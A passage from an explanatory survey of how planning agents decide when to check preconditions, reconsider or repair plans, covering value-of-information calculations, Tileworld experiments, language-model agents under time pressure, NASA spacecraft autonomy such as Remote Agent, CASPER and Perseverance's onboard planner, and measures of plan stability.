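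These benchmarks don't separate opportunities from harmful changes. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by placing a complete solution to each task where the agent is likely to find it, for example in a file called "solution.sh". The solution is there from the beginning, so the experiment tests whether agents use an unexpected advantage, but not whether they detect a change.

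On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, they saw a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of runs but used it in fewer than 7%. The three models tested were weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

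Engländer and colleagues used another language model to classify the written reasoning from runs in which agents ignored the solution. They found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, though an agent might have good reason to distrust such a file. In most of these runs, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. When the researchers put the solution directly into the agents' instructions, the agents used it and completed many more tasks, so they could understand it.

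More reasoning made agents more likely to use the solutions they found, with one model using them on Terminal-Bench 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high. Taking away a dedicated file-editing tool also helped, perhaps because agents then had to examine the surrounding files. So did telling agents to investigate every file they discovered, and the prompt that worked best with planted solutions also gave the best results on the original tasks. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training agents to use unexpected information, including removing files and putting them back partway through a task, but none worked.

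## A road that may be closed: when a check is worth its cost

A list of facts to watch is useful only if a system checks them, and each check can use up money, time or computation. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2000), Craig Boutilier worked out how to decide which checks are worth making. In his example, a traveller plans to go from A through B to C. The road from B to C may be closed, and the traveller can pay to find out.

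Boutilier saw problems with both usual approaches. A traveller who monitors the whole route from the start pays for hours of news about a distant road, and may change route because of a traffic jam that would have cleared in time. A traveller who checks nothing saves that money but may not learn of a jam until stuck in it, when the remaining options are poor.

### What one check is worth

Suppose the trip is worth 100 if the road is open. Taking a detour from B is worth 60, and running into the closure and then finding another way is worth 40. The road has a 0.2 chance of being closed. Without a check, the traveller should risk the road, because its expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88, compared with 60 for the detour.

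With a perfectly reliable report at B, the traveller takes the detour only when the road is closed. The expected value rises to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92, so the report is worth 4.

The report makes no difference when the road is open, which gives a shorter way to reach the same answer: 0.2 × (60 − 40) = 4. In general, a check pays if

chance of failure × (value if discovered early − value if discovered late) > cost of the check

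The left-hand side is the *expected value of information*. Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025), in *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, credit Howard with first describing the value of information in 1966. *Sensible Planning* applied the same reasoning to robots that have to choose between sensing operations. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, applies it to agents that can measure the damage after a failure before choosing a response.

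A check is worthless if no result would change the plan. For example, if the detour were worth only 40, the traveller would lose nothing by driving up to the barrier to look. The formula applies only if the traveller would drive on without a report. If the chance of a closure were above two thirds, the detour would be the better default, and a report would help only if it showed that the road was open. The report is worth most, about 13, when the chance is two thirds and the traveller has no reason to prefer either route.

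### When the check can be wrong

Now suppose the report is wrong 10% of the time, whether the road is open or closed. Over 100 trips, the road is closed on 20, and the report correctly gives a warning on 18 of these. The road is open on the other 80, and the report gives a false alarm on 8. That makes 26 warnings, of which 18 are right. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

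P(closed | warning) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

After a warning, driving on is worth about 0.31 × 100 + 0.69 × 40 = 58.5. The detour is worth 60, so it is slightly better and the traveller should take it. If the report is "open", the chance of a closure falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03, and driving on is worth 98.4. Averaging over both reports gives 0.26 × 60 + 0.74 × 98.4 ≈ 88.4, only 0.4 better than having no report. If each report costs 3, the traveller should buy the perfect one and decline the unreliable one.

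An error rate of 10% removes 90% of the report's value because the road is usually open. The 18 correct warnings gain 20 each, or 360 in total, while the 8 false alarms lose 40 each, or 320. A report that missed 10% of closures but never gave a false alarm would still be worth 3.6, compared with 0.8 for one that caught every closure but gave false alarms on 10% of open roads. If both error rates were above one ninth, the traveller would do best to ignore the report.

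### When to check

The traveller could also check before leaving A, when a route that avoids B is still available. Suppose half the closures happen before the traveller leaves A and half while the traveller is on the way to B, and that closed roads stay closed. A perfect report costs 3 at either place. The table gives the expected value of each policy, minus the cost of reports, for a good and a poor alternative route from A.

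| Policy | Alternative from A worth 85 | Alternative from A worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 88 | 88 |
| Check at A only | 89.5 | 88 |
| Check at B only | 89 | 89 |
| Check at A, and again at B if the road was open | 88.8 | 87.3 |

With the good alternative, either check is worthwhile if it is the only one. But making both checks is worse than checking only at A, because the first check leaves fewer closures for the second to find. With the poor alternative, it is better to wait until B to check. The traveller therefore can't decide whether to check at A without considering what to do at B.

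Unreliable reports can have the opposite effect and make each other more valuable. If the report with 10% errors costs 1, a single one isn't worth buying because it gains only 0.4. But the traveller could buy a second report whenever the first is a warning, and take the detour only if both are warnings. If the two reports make errors independently, this policy gains 2.92 for an average cost of 1.26, but a traveller who evaluated one report at a time would miss it because they would never buy the first.

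### Planning the checks in advance

Boutilier treats the whole series of choices as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for making a sequence of decisions when the true state is hidden. The decision-maker keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation. It also updates them as time passes, because old information becomes less reliable. In one of Boutilier's test problems, a true precondition has a 5% chance of failing at each step, and a failed one has a 10% chance of recovering. A precondition that certainly holds now is therefore 95% likely to hold one step later and about 91% likely after two.

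Before each action in the plan, the system chooses which of the remaining preconditions to check, if any. It then uses the results to decide whether to continue with the plan or switch to the best alternative. An algorithm can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. It first calculates when to continue at that step, for every possible set of probabilities, then uses the answer to decide which checks are worthwhile just before it, and so on back to the start.

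This takes an enormous amount of computation. A plan with n preconditions has 2ⁿ possible states, up to 2ⁿ combinations of checks and up to 2ⁿ sets of results. With three preconditions there are only eight of each, but the system may respond differently to each set of results. If it has four ways to continue after each of eight results, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 strategies for a single combination of checks. Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but Boutilier's solver still took 2.7 hours on an easy three-step problem, and he stopped it after 21 hours on another.

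His approximation solves a separate problem for each precondition, as if it were the only one that could fail. Each problem has just two states, one possible check and two possible results. While carrying out the plan, the system checks every precondition whose solution calls for a check, and abandons the plan if any solution calls for that.

This can make the system too optimistic, because many small risks add up. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if it succeeds and 40 if it fails, while abandoning it is worth 80. It has ten preconditions, each with a 5% chance of failing. If the system considers only one precondition at a time, it values continuing at 97. But the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%, so continuing is worth about 76, and the system should abandon the plan. A second version of the method reduces this error. It works back from the last precondition and lowers the value of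 getting past each earlier one to allow for later failures.

The approximation took about 6 seconds on the problem that had taken 2.7 hours, and about 4 hours to prepare for a 400-step plan. On the three-step problem, Boutilier compared the approximation with the optimal policy for 1,331 combinations of starting probabilities. Both the simple and adjusted versions came within 5% of the optimal value on average, though their worst errors were 17% and 14%, respectively. The simple version always made the best decision when every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold. This is encouraging because few people would start a plan with doubtful preconditions. On a five-step problem, the adjustment improved decisions by nearly 11% on average when the probabilities were between 80% and 90%.

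These results don't show how close the method comes to the optimum on long plans, because nobody could compute the optimum there. The model also assumes that preconditions fail independently, but a snowstorm may close several roads at once. Boutilier thought correlated failures would be fairly easy to add. He also suggested saving effort by monitoring only for critical points, after which abandoning the plan carries a large penalty. A driver's critical point might be the last exit before a long bridge.

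### Bold and cautious agents

Even when information takes no effort to gather, a machine needs time to think about it, and the world may change in the meantime. The problem is worse when the computer is slow, as on a spacecraft. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated world for studying this problem. A robot on a grid carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at rates that the experimenter sets.

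*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare *bold* agents, which rarely reconsider a plan before completing it, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider at every step. In these experiments, sticking to a plan could improve an agent's performance, which depended on how often the agent reconsidered and how fast the world changed.

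Schut and Wooldridge (2001) extended this work in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*. Their agent scored points by reaching holes on a 20-by-20 grid before they disappeared. Making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps, and the speed of the world varied from 1 to 80. They measured effectiveness as the points an agent scored divided by the points it could have scored, over 25 runs of 15,000 steps for each setting.

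When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and the cautious agent did better once the world's speed passed about 28. As planning took longer, the cautious agent's performance fell the most. When each plan took four steps, it spent about four fifths of its time planning, because it made a new plan after every move.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack ran a larger experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel and could earn more by matching tiles to holes of the same shape. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 speeds, with 51 runs of 80,000 time steps for each combination. Her most committed agent ignored new options that conflicted with its current plan unless they seemed especially important. It did better on average than the least committed agent at every speed, but the difference was not statistically significant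 at the slowest and fastest speeds.

Pollack attributes this to two effects of a faster world. New options arrive more often and leave less time to consider them, so it becomes more useful to ignore most of them. But the agent also completes fewer tasks, so missing a good option does more harm. The advantage of commitment therefore grows at first and then shrinks as the world speeds up. Unlike Schut and Wooldridge, she found no speed at which the cautious agent did better. This may be because her committed agent could still respond to important options, while their bold agent ignored everything until it had finished its plan.

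### Deciding when to reconsider

A fixed policy can't suit both slow and fast worlds. Schut and Wooldridge's review *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2001) describes an approach by Russell and Wefald, who treat thinking as one of the actions an agent can choose. At each moment, the agent has a default action, such as the next step of its plan. It thinks further only if

expected improvement in the action − cost of the time spent thinking > 0

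This is the same rule as for buying a traffic report, except that thinking takes time instead of money. Russell and Wefald consider one piece of thinking at a time to keep the calculation manageable. Their method can therefore lead an agent to skip a piece of thinking that is worthwhile only when combined with another, just as the traveller refuses a first report because only two together are worth buying.

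Schut and Wooldridge built an adaptive agent on this basis. It compares the distance to its current target with a rough estimate of how close a better target might be, and carries on if

distance to target < average distance to a square on the grid / expected number of new holes since it last reconsidered

For example, suppose the average distance is 10 and the target is 6 steps away. If the agent expects one new hole, it carries on, because 6 is less than 10. If it expects two, the right-hand side falls to 5 and the agent reconsiders. It doesn't need to know where the new holes are or whether they exist.

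When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every speed. When planning took four steps, it was only about as effective as the bold agent, though it made far fewer moves. Whether that is an improvement depends on what each move uses up, such as fuel. The rule also leaves out the time that reconsidering takes, although the theory behind it counts that time against reconsidering. In the experiments, the agent reconsidered sooner when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge justify this on the grounds that more can change while the agent plans, but longer planning also makes each reconsideration take more time.

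Surprisingly, the bold agent sometimes beat the cautious one even when planning took no time. This may be because an agent that always heads for the nearest hole keeps changing direction. Agents based on language models have a similar problem. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a language model replan at every step, every second step, every fourth step and so on, in a game similar to Minecraft and in a search through a network with hidden connections. Both environments waited while the model planned, but replanning at an intermediate frequency still gave better results than replanning at every step or never. In the network, the agent that replanned at every step retraced its path the most.

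Paglieri and colleagues therefore consider the erratic behaviour that frequent replanning can cause, as well as computation and delay. An agent should replan only if the expected improvement outweighs all three. Models told to plan only when necessary often planned every time or not at all, but training them worked. A model with 8 billion parameters that had learned when to plan scored slightly higher than one with 70 billion that hadn't had this training, while generating 85% less text.

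Delay matters much more when the environment keeps changing while the agent plans. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested language models on three games that advanced one step each time the model had generated a set number of tokens, or short pieces of text. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per game step, but 0.05 when it had 4,000. In Snake, for example, it worked out a route while the snake kept moving, then followed the outdated route into a wall.

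An agent that gave a quick answer at every step coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones. Wen and colleagues got better results by running two models at once. One planned without interruption, while the other chose each move using the latest view of the game and whatever the planner had written so far. Together they scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hard levels. The main tests used DeepSeek V3 and R1, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

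### Where the numbers come from

Boutilier's model needs a lot of information before the plan starts: how likely each precondition is to fail or recover, how good the best alternative is at every point, how much is lost by attempting an action that can't work, and how accurate each check is and what resources it uses. A road authority's records might supply the closure rates. A planner could calculate the alternatives in advance by removing the road from its map. Comparing past road reports with what drivers found could help estimate how accurate the reports are.

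A rough estimate of the chance of a closure is sometimes enough. At a price of 3, a perfect report is worth buying if that chance is anywhere between 0.15 and 0.925. The decision is much more sensitive to errors in the report. If the chance of a closure is 0.2, the report must be wrong less than 2.8% of the time to be worth 3.

Schut and Wooldridge assumed that their agent knows how often holes appear and that this rate never changes. They considered these assumptions very demanding and planned to have the agent learn such rates from experience.

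Designers can also measure the value of sensing directly, by withholding it. Krishna and colleagues let robots trained for seven simulated tasks observe their surroundings only at fixed intervals, and recorded how much their performance fell. Most of the robots did just as well when they looked only once every five steps. On three tasks that involved handling objects on a table, including threading a needle, they did nearly as well with a single look at the start.

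However, nothing unexpected happened in these simulations, and the sensors were perfect. In a separate test in which a robot's moves sometimes went wrong at random, looking was more valuable when there was more randomness and when the robot's model of the world was less accurate. A designer who measures the value of checks in a predictable simulation will therefore probably underestimate their value in the real world.

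An agent can also learn to make the decision without estimating any of these quantities separately. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a road, in versions that kept moving while the model reasoned. They started with slow games and gradually sped them up, and they gave the model new observations partway through its reasoning. They compared it with a model trained on games that paused for reasoning and with one that had to act within a fixed reasoning limit. The table shows how often each model won a Frogger task it hadn't trained on, in which the frog has to cross the road and return.

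| Tokens before the game moves on | Trained on games that wait | Fixed limit on reasoning | Trained to choose when to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The model trained on games that wait for each move never made a bad move, but cars hit it while it was thinking. The model with a fixed limit always acted in time but lost because it moved into traffic. The third model made some errors of both kinds. Its training required slowing the game down at first, which Schneider and colleagues acknowledge isn't possible in the physical world.

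## Spacecraft that replan on slow computers

A spacecraft also has to plan while its surroundings change, but with far less computing power. In 2005, a desktop computer could carry out 2,000 to 3,000 million instructions per second. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) report in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* that a spacecraft computer could usually carry out only 5 to 25 million, because electric power on board is scarce.

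Asking ground controllers for help also takes time. A satellite in low orbit typically has eight contacts a day with ground stations, each about ten minutes long, and some deep-space missions go several weeks without one. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a spacecraft there would wait 25 minutes for an answer even if someone on Earth replied immediately.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe on its way to an asteroid. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three parts. A planner turned goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, into a schedule. An executive carried out the schedule by breaking each activity into commands. A diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out which components had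 failed.

The team couldn't rely on a real fault occurring during the experiment, so they simulated faults by feeding the software false sensor readings. In one test, the camera's power switch seemed to be stuck on. The executive tried several times to switch the camera off, then requested a new plan, and the planner produced one that left the camera on. Other faults needed no new plan. When an electronic unit stopped communicating, the executive reset it. When the spacecraft pointed in slightly the wrong direction, Livingstone diagnosed a thruster valve stuck shut. It couldn't identify which of two valves was stuck, but the same change of steering mode would work in both cases.

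Remote Agent's planner took about four hours to make a three-day plan, using a quarter of the capacity of a 25 MHz processor. So after a serious fault, the executive kept the spacecraft idle in a safe configuration until the new plan was ready. Waiting suits a probe cruising through empty space, where a delay of a few hours rarely does any harm.

Spacecraft also have a more drastic fallback, *safe mode*, in which they stop their normal work and wait for instructions from Earth. It protects the spacecraft but can take a lot of staff time. Deep Space 1 went into safe mode on 6 May, before the experiment began, and recovery took about a week. Because of this delay and the need to prepare for the asteroid, the experiment lost two of its three planned weeks.

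Remote Agent took control at about 11 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May. At about 7 the next morning, staff noticed that it hadn't shut down the ion engine when it should have. According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the part that issues commands had stopped while other parts kept running. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The programmers had left out a safeguard to keep the two from interfering with each other, so the outcome depended on which process acted first. The order that caused the failure had never occurred in thousands of these races on the ground.

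Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the executive's code, so Livingstone couldn't diagnose this fault. The ground team had a list of expected commands and their times, and first noticed the trouble when a command was missing.

The spacecraft was in no danger. Staff used simple commands to gather information, stopped the experiment, and found the cause by late afternoon. They wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. Instead, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight. They judged that the bug was very unlikely to recur in such a short time and prepared a procedure in case it did. During this second run, on 21 May, a lost message left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The error was harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives.

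### Iterative repair

Remote Agent planned in batches, with each plan covering a period of days. In *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000) proposed keeping a single plan and updating it continuously. Their planner, CASPER, was developed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). It repeatedly enters new goals and sensor readings into the plan, predicts how the rest of the plan will go, and repairs the plan if it finds a problem.

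The prediction consists of timelines, one for each thing the planner has to track, such as power, memory or the direction the spacecraft is pointing. A *conflict* is a period in which a timeline breaks a rule. CASPER removes conflicts one at a time, a method called *iterative repair*. For example, a satellite may have 100 watts to spare and a plan to transmit data from 10:00 to 10:20, using 60 watts. If the planner adds a 70-watt observation of a volcano from 10:10 to 10:15, the two activities together need 130 watts during those five minutes, which creates a conflict.

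1. The power timeline shows a demand of 130 watts from 10:10 to 10:15, which is a conflict.
2. The planner could delete either activity or move one. The observation can't move, because that is when the satellite passes over the volcano. The planner moves the transmission to the next ground station, at 11:40.
3. The planner updates the timelines. Power is now sufficient, but the data stays on board longer, so the memory will be full at 11:00. This is a new conflict.
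4. The planner deletes a less important observation at 10:50. No conflicts remain, so the repair is complete.

Fixing one conflict can cause another, and the planner may have to try many combinations of fixes. CASPER doesn't try to minimise the number of changes, though other researchers later made that a formal objective.

A planner must also avoid changing an activity that has already begun. CASPER therefore locks every activity due to start before the planner can finish its current round of repairs, a window of seconds in the original design.

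Chien and colleagues tested CASPER on a simulated comet lander that had to drill for samples, heat them in ovens and send back the results over about 80 hours. The lander started with 24 science goals. Drilling times varied at random, and each oven had a 50% chance of failing. They compared CASPER with a system that stopped work and planned from scratch after each failure, and with one that never revised its plan. The table gives averages for runs in which all three used pessimistic estimates of time and resources to plan.

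| Method | Invalid commands | Science goals achieved | Seconds to correct the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1.3 |
| Planning from scratch after a failure | 13.8 | 10.6 | 23.1 |
| No revision | 48.2 | 1.7 | – |

The simulator updated the plan about 18,000 times per run, mostly with new battery readings, but only 86 of these updates caused conflicts that needed a repair. CASPER could ignore the rest because it checked the predicted timelines for conflicts. Like PLANEX, it could miss opportunities. For example, if drilling finished early, nothing prompted it to add another sample.

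In tests, CASPER took about a second to repair a plan on a workstation with a 359 MHz processor, so the result can't be used to predict its speed on a spacecraft's computer.

### A slow planner and a fast executive

CASPER's main test in space was on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA satellite launched in 2000. CASPER was part of the Autonomous Sciencecraft, a software package that began controlling observations in January 2004. The package ran on the data recorder's processor, not the satellite's main computer. This processor could execute about 8 million instructions per second, of which the package could use about 4 million. CASPER took tens of minutes to make a plan, even though the engineers had limited its model to a few resources.

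An observation usually lasted eight seconds, too short for CASPER to supervise it in progress. A separate executive, SCL, did this instead. It turned the plan into detailed commands and responded within seconds. Below SCL, the satellite's original flight software controlled the hardware and had its own fault protection.

All three layers enforced the most important safety rules. For instance, an instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long, so CASPER scheduled a switch-off soon enough after every switch-on. If the instrument stayed on anyway, SCL sent another command to switch it off, and if that didn't work, the flight software shut it down. Ground staff also checked the commands for missing switch-offs. If the instrument covers were open while the satellite pointed near the Sun, the flight software put the satellite into safe mode.

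SCL was supposed to check each command's preconditions before sending it, then confirm that it had arrived and had the expected effect. But some sensor readings came too slowly for this. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* acknowledges that the engineers left out several checks on time-critical commands, and that SCL could no longer ensure that those commands were safe.

Memory limited how far ahead CASPER could plan in detail. A week's work included about 100 observations, which broke down into some 7,800 activities. Storing the whole week as individual commands would have taken about 224 MB, but CASPER had only 32 MB. It kept a rough plan for the week, planned the next day in more detail, and worked out individual commands only about six hours ahead, which took about 16 MB. It also deleted activities once they ended. Planning every command a week ahead would have helped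 little anyway, because much of the plan would have changed by then.

### Detecting floods and eruptions

EO-1's main scientific camera recorded each scene in 220 bands, or narrow ranges of wavelength. The onboard software could handle only 12 of these, and it used six to detect clouds. It used the other six to look for particular events, mostly by comparing each pixel's brightness with fixed thresholds.

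To detect an eruption, the spacecraft compared the number of unusually hot pixels in an image with the number in an earlier one. For floods, it compared the areas of water and land in the same way, though clouds or heavy smoke could make this method fail. For a freezing lake, it divided the number of ice pixels by the total number of ice and water pixels.

If the software detected fresh lava on Mount Etna, for example, it sent CASPER a goal to photograph the volcano again. CASPER found the next suitable pass and added the necessary activities, such as turning the satellite, preparing the camera and taking calibration images. It also made sure there would be enough power and memory. SCL then carried out the revised plan. If an image showed nothing new or was too cloudy, the software could delete it and choose another target.

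These detectors alerted the planner to opportunities it couldn't have found in its own timelines. But the satellite couldn't choose targets freely, because ground staff had to upload the possible follow-up scene beforehand, along with the times the satellite would pass over it. Scientists wanted to be able to request five more images after an eruption, but this would have required predicting passes several weeks ahead. Even a two-week forecast could be off by a couple of seconds, a large error for an eight-second observation. Ground staff also still managed the wheels that turned the satellite.

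According to JPL, the software cut the time to respond to an event from several days to several hours. By August 2005, it had made more than 300 follow-up decisions. It also cut the data that the satellite had to send from 97,350 MB of images of volcanoes, ice and floods to 837 MB, a factor of 116. JPL describes this as a hundredfold increase in scientific return for each unit of data. That description is generous, because this is true only if the discarded data had no scientific value.

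The savings on the ground are easier to interpret. The mission's yearly operating cost fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and JPL attributes about half of the reduction to the software. Staff also used the software to produce new schedules within hours after the breakdown of two ground stations that normally provided more than half of the contacts.

About 25 anomalies had occurred by July 2005, and four of them caused images to be lost. The most common cause was an error in the software's model of the satellite. For example, the instruments received some commands several seconds late, which the ground tests had missed because they used simulated instruments. Engineers corrected the model so that SCL sent these commands earlier. The Autonomous Sciencecraft stayed in use until 2017.

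### Perseverance

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021. At first, ground staff gave its activities fixed start times. They couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how much heating a motor would need, so they allowed extra time, and the rover could end up awake with nothing to do. This wasted energy because the rover uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, so it has to sleep for parts of the day.

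Since 5 October 2023, a planner on the rover has adjusted the times of its activities. According to Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, the planner runs when a new plan takes effect, when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails, and when one ends much earlier or later than expected. It also runs about once an hour while the rover is awake. By 25 September 2025, it had run 10,688 times over 656 Martian days, or about 16 times a day.

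Running the planner only at these moments saves computation, and the planner itself is simple. It places activities in the schedule one at a time and never changes an earlier choice. It can therefore miss a schedule that would fit more in, but the engineers proved that it always finishes. Their formula for its running time includes a term that grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the number could make the planner take up to eight times as long.

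Like CASPER, the planner locks activities that are about to start. The engineers developed a way to predict how long each planning run would take and adjust the locked period to match, but decided the benefit didn't justify the extra code and testing. The rover therefore uses a fixed period. If the planner finishes early, the rover can still bring the next activity forward.

Ground staff still decide what the rover does and set limits on when it may do it. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, Waldram (2025) describes how JPL introduced the planner in stages. At first, it could change the start times and durations of activities but not their order. Later, it could also reorder activities within limits set by the staff, make drives longer, and add optional activities if there was enough time and energy. Staff don't let planned drives take the battery below 40% of its charge, and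 the rover can cut a drive short if the charge falls too low.

The optional activities give some idea of the savings. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the activities that staff had scheduled directly. With the energy it saves, the rover also needs fewer days just to recharge, so it can reach scientific sites sooner. Because it can measure the actual temperature, it can start heating an instrument later on a warm day.

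Some of the saved energy still goes to waste. Ground staff use a model that underestimates how much charge will be left, so they plan too little work. The battery may then fill up while the rover is asleep, and the planner has to keep the computer on to avoid overcharging the battery. Waldram suggests scheduling more optional activities, improving the energy model and letting the battery run lower.

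Problems with the new system accounted for 25 of the mission's 159 incident reports in roughly its first year and a half. This count includes mistakes in ground procedures, and six of the reports involved activities that failed. None of the problems forced staff to return to fixed start times.

Even when AI plans the rover's route in detail, the planning can still take place on Earth. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a December 2025 test, led by JPL's operations centre, in which Anthropic's Claude models chose waypoints from the images and data that human planners normally use. Claude did some of the ground staff's work, whereas the onboard planner handles changes that happen after the plan has reached Mars.

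### Choosing a target within 90 seconds

EO-1 usually had to wait for a later pass to follow up on an event. Since 2025, JPL has been testing Dynamic Targeting, in which a satellite looks ahead and chooses what to photograph on the same pass. Business Today's *No humans needed* (2025) reports that the first test used CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite with a processor designed to run AI.

The satellite's only camera doesn't face forward, so the satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees to photograph the area ahead, as *AI system helps satellites make their own decisions* explains. The onboard software finds the clouds in this picture and works out where the camera could get a clear view. The satellite then turns back and either photographs the ground below or skips the image if clouds are in the way.

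According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter*, all this takes 60 to 90 seconds. At 7.5 kilometres per second, the satellite travels 450 to 675 kilometres in that time. If the analysis took longer, the satellite would miss the target, and there is no time to consult ground controllers. The decision is also much simpler than CASPER's, because the software only has to choose where to point the camera during the next minute or so.

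Avoiding clouds could save a lot of memory and transmission time, since clouds cover more than half of the Earth's middle latitudes at any moment. After the first test, JPL planned to use the same method to look for storms, wildfires and volcanic eruptions.

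## Plan stability: repairing a plan with few changes

CASPER repairs a spacecraft's plan until no conflicts remain, but it doesn't try to keep the changes small. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues argued in *Plan stability* (2006) that a planner should try to keep them small. They borrowed the word "stability" from control theory to describe how similar a new plan is to the one it replaces, and tested whether repairing a plan preserves more stability than replanning from scratch.

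According to *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, Fox and her colleagues valued stability partly for its measurable effects on planning time and plan quality. They also thought stability would reduce the mental effort of people watching the plan and the strain on the system carrying it out. For example, human controllers have to approve changes to a Mars rover's plan. If only two of fifty actions are new, they can concentrate on those two and their consequences, but a completely different plan needs a full review.

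Another argument for stable plans was that they would help robots or programs working side by side predict each other's behaviour. Babli, Sapena and Onaindia point out in *Plan Commitment* (2023) that nobody had tested this in a group.

### Counting the changes

Fox and colleagues measured stability by plan distance. For an old plan π and a new plan π′, the distance is

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

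The first term counts the actions the new plan drops, and the second counts the actions it adds. Each repetition of an action counts separately, so if the only difference is that the old plan waters a plant three times and the new one waters it twice, the distance is 1.

*Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that has to fetch a key on a grid. Cells are numbered by column and row, starting from (0,0) in the bottom left corner. The agent plans a route from (4,0) to the key at (0,3). After one move, at (3,0), it discovers a wall across its path. It can take a new route along the bottom of the grid, or go back, walk round the wall and rejoin the old route at (3,2).

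| Plan | Route | Moves | Added | Dropped | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plan | (4,0), (3,0), (3,1), (3,2), (2,2), (1,2), (0,2), (0,3) | 7 | – | – | – |
| Fresh route | (3,0), (2,0), (1,0), (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (0,3) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Detour | (3,0), (4,0), (4,1), (4,2), (3,2), (2,2), (1,2), (0,2), (0,3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The detour is more stable because it reuses four of the old moves, while the fresh route reuses only the last one. (Both distances include the agent's first move as a dropped move, although the agent has already made it. Without that move they would be 10 and 6.) But the detour is two moves longer, which plan distance doesn't measure.

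Plan distance also ignores the order of actions. If two plans contain the same two actions, opening a valve and starting a pump, but in opposite orders, the distance between them is 0, even though one may work and the other may cause a flood. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest also comparing the plans' causal links, which can differ even when the actions are the same.

Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, propose a measure that takes account of both order and outcome. They find the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in both plans, count the actions left over, and divide by the total number of actions in the two plans. For the valve and the pump, one action matches and two of the four are left over, which gives a plan difference of 0.5. They also work out what fraction of all facts would differ between the two final states, and combine the two numbers:

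proximity = 1 − α × plan difference − (1 − α) × state difference

The weight α is normally 0.5. Patrón and Birch argue for this measure but don't test it. Saetti and Scala keep the simpler count, which is easier to build into a planner.

### Repairing flaws one at a time

Fox and colleagues built their repair method on LPG, a planner that uses local search (Gerevini, Saetti and Serina, 2003). LPG starts with a flawed plan and makes small changes one at a time until no flaws remain. The usual flaw is a precondition that nothing makes true. LPG can fix it by adding an action that makes the precondition true, or by removing the action that needs it. It usually picks the change that it estimates will leave the least work to do, but sometimes picks one at random to avoid getting stuck.

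The repair version, LPG-adapt, starts from the old plan. If someone closes the door while the parcel robot from the first section is in the mailroom with its gripper full, the repair could go like this:

1. Driving through the door requires it to be open, so the planner adds "open door".
2. Opening the door requires an empty gripper, so the planner adds "put down parcel" before it.
3. Putting the parcel down in the office requires the robot to be holding it, so the planner adds "pick up parcel" after the door is open.

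De Giacomo and colleagues' method finds this repair by exhaustive search. LPG-adapt works directly on the flaws, but it can make changes that it later has to undo. It might remove the drive through the door, for example, and put it back after finding that the robot can't reach the office.

In the experiments, LPG-based repair produced more stable plans than replanning, and did so more efficiently. This makes sense when a disturbance is small, because the old plan then has few flaws and the search starts close to a solution. However, local search isn't guaranteed to find the plan closest to the original.

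### Finding the smallest possible change

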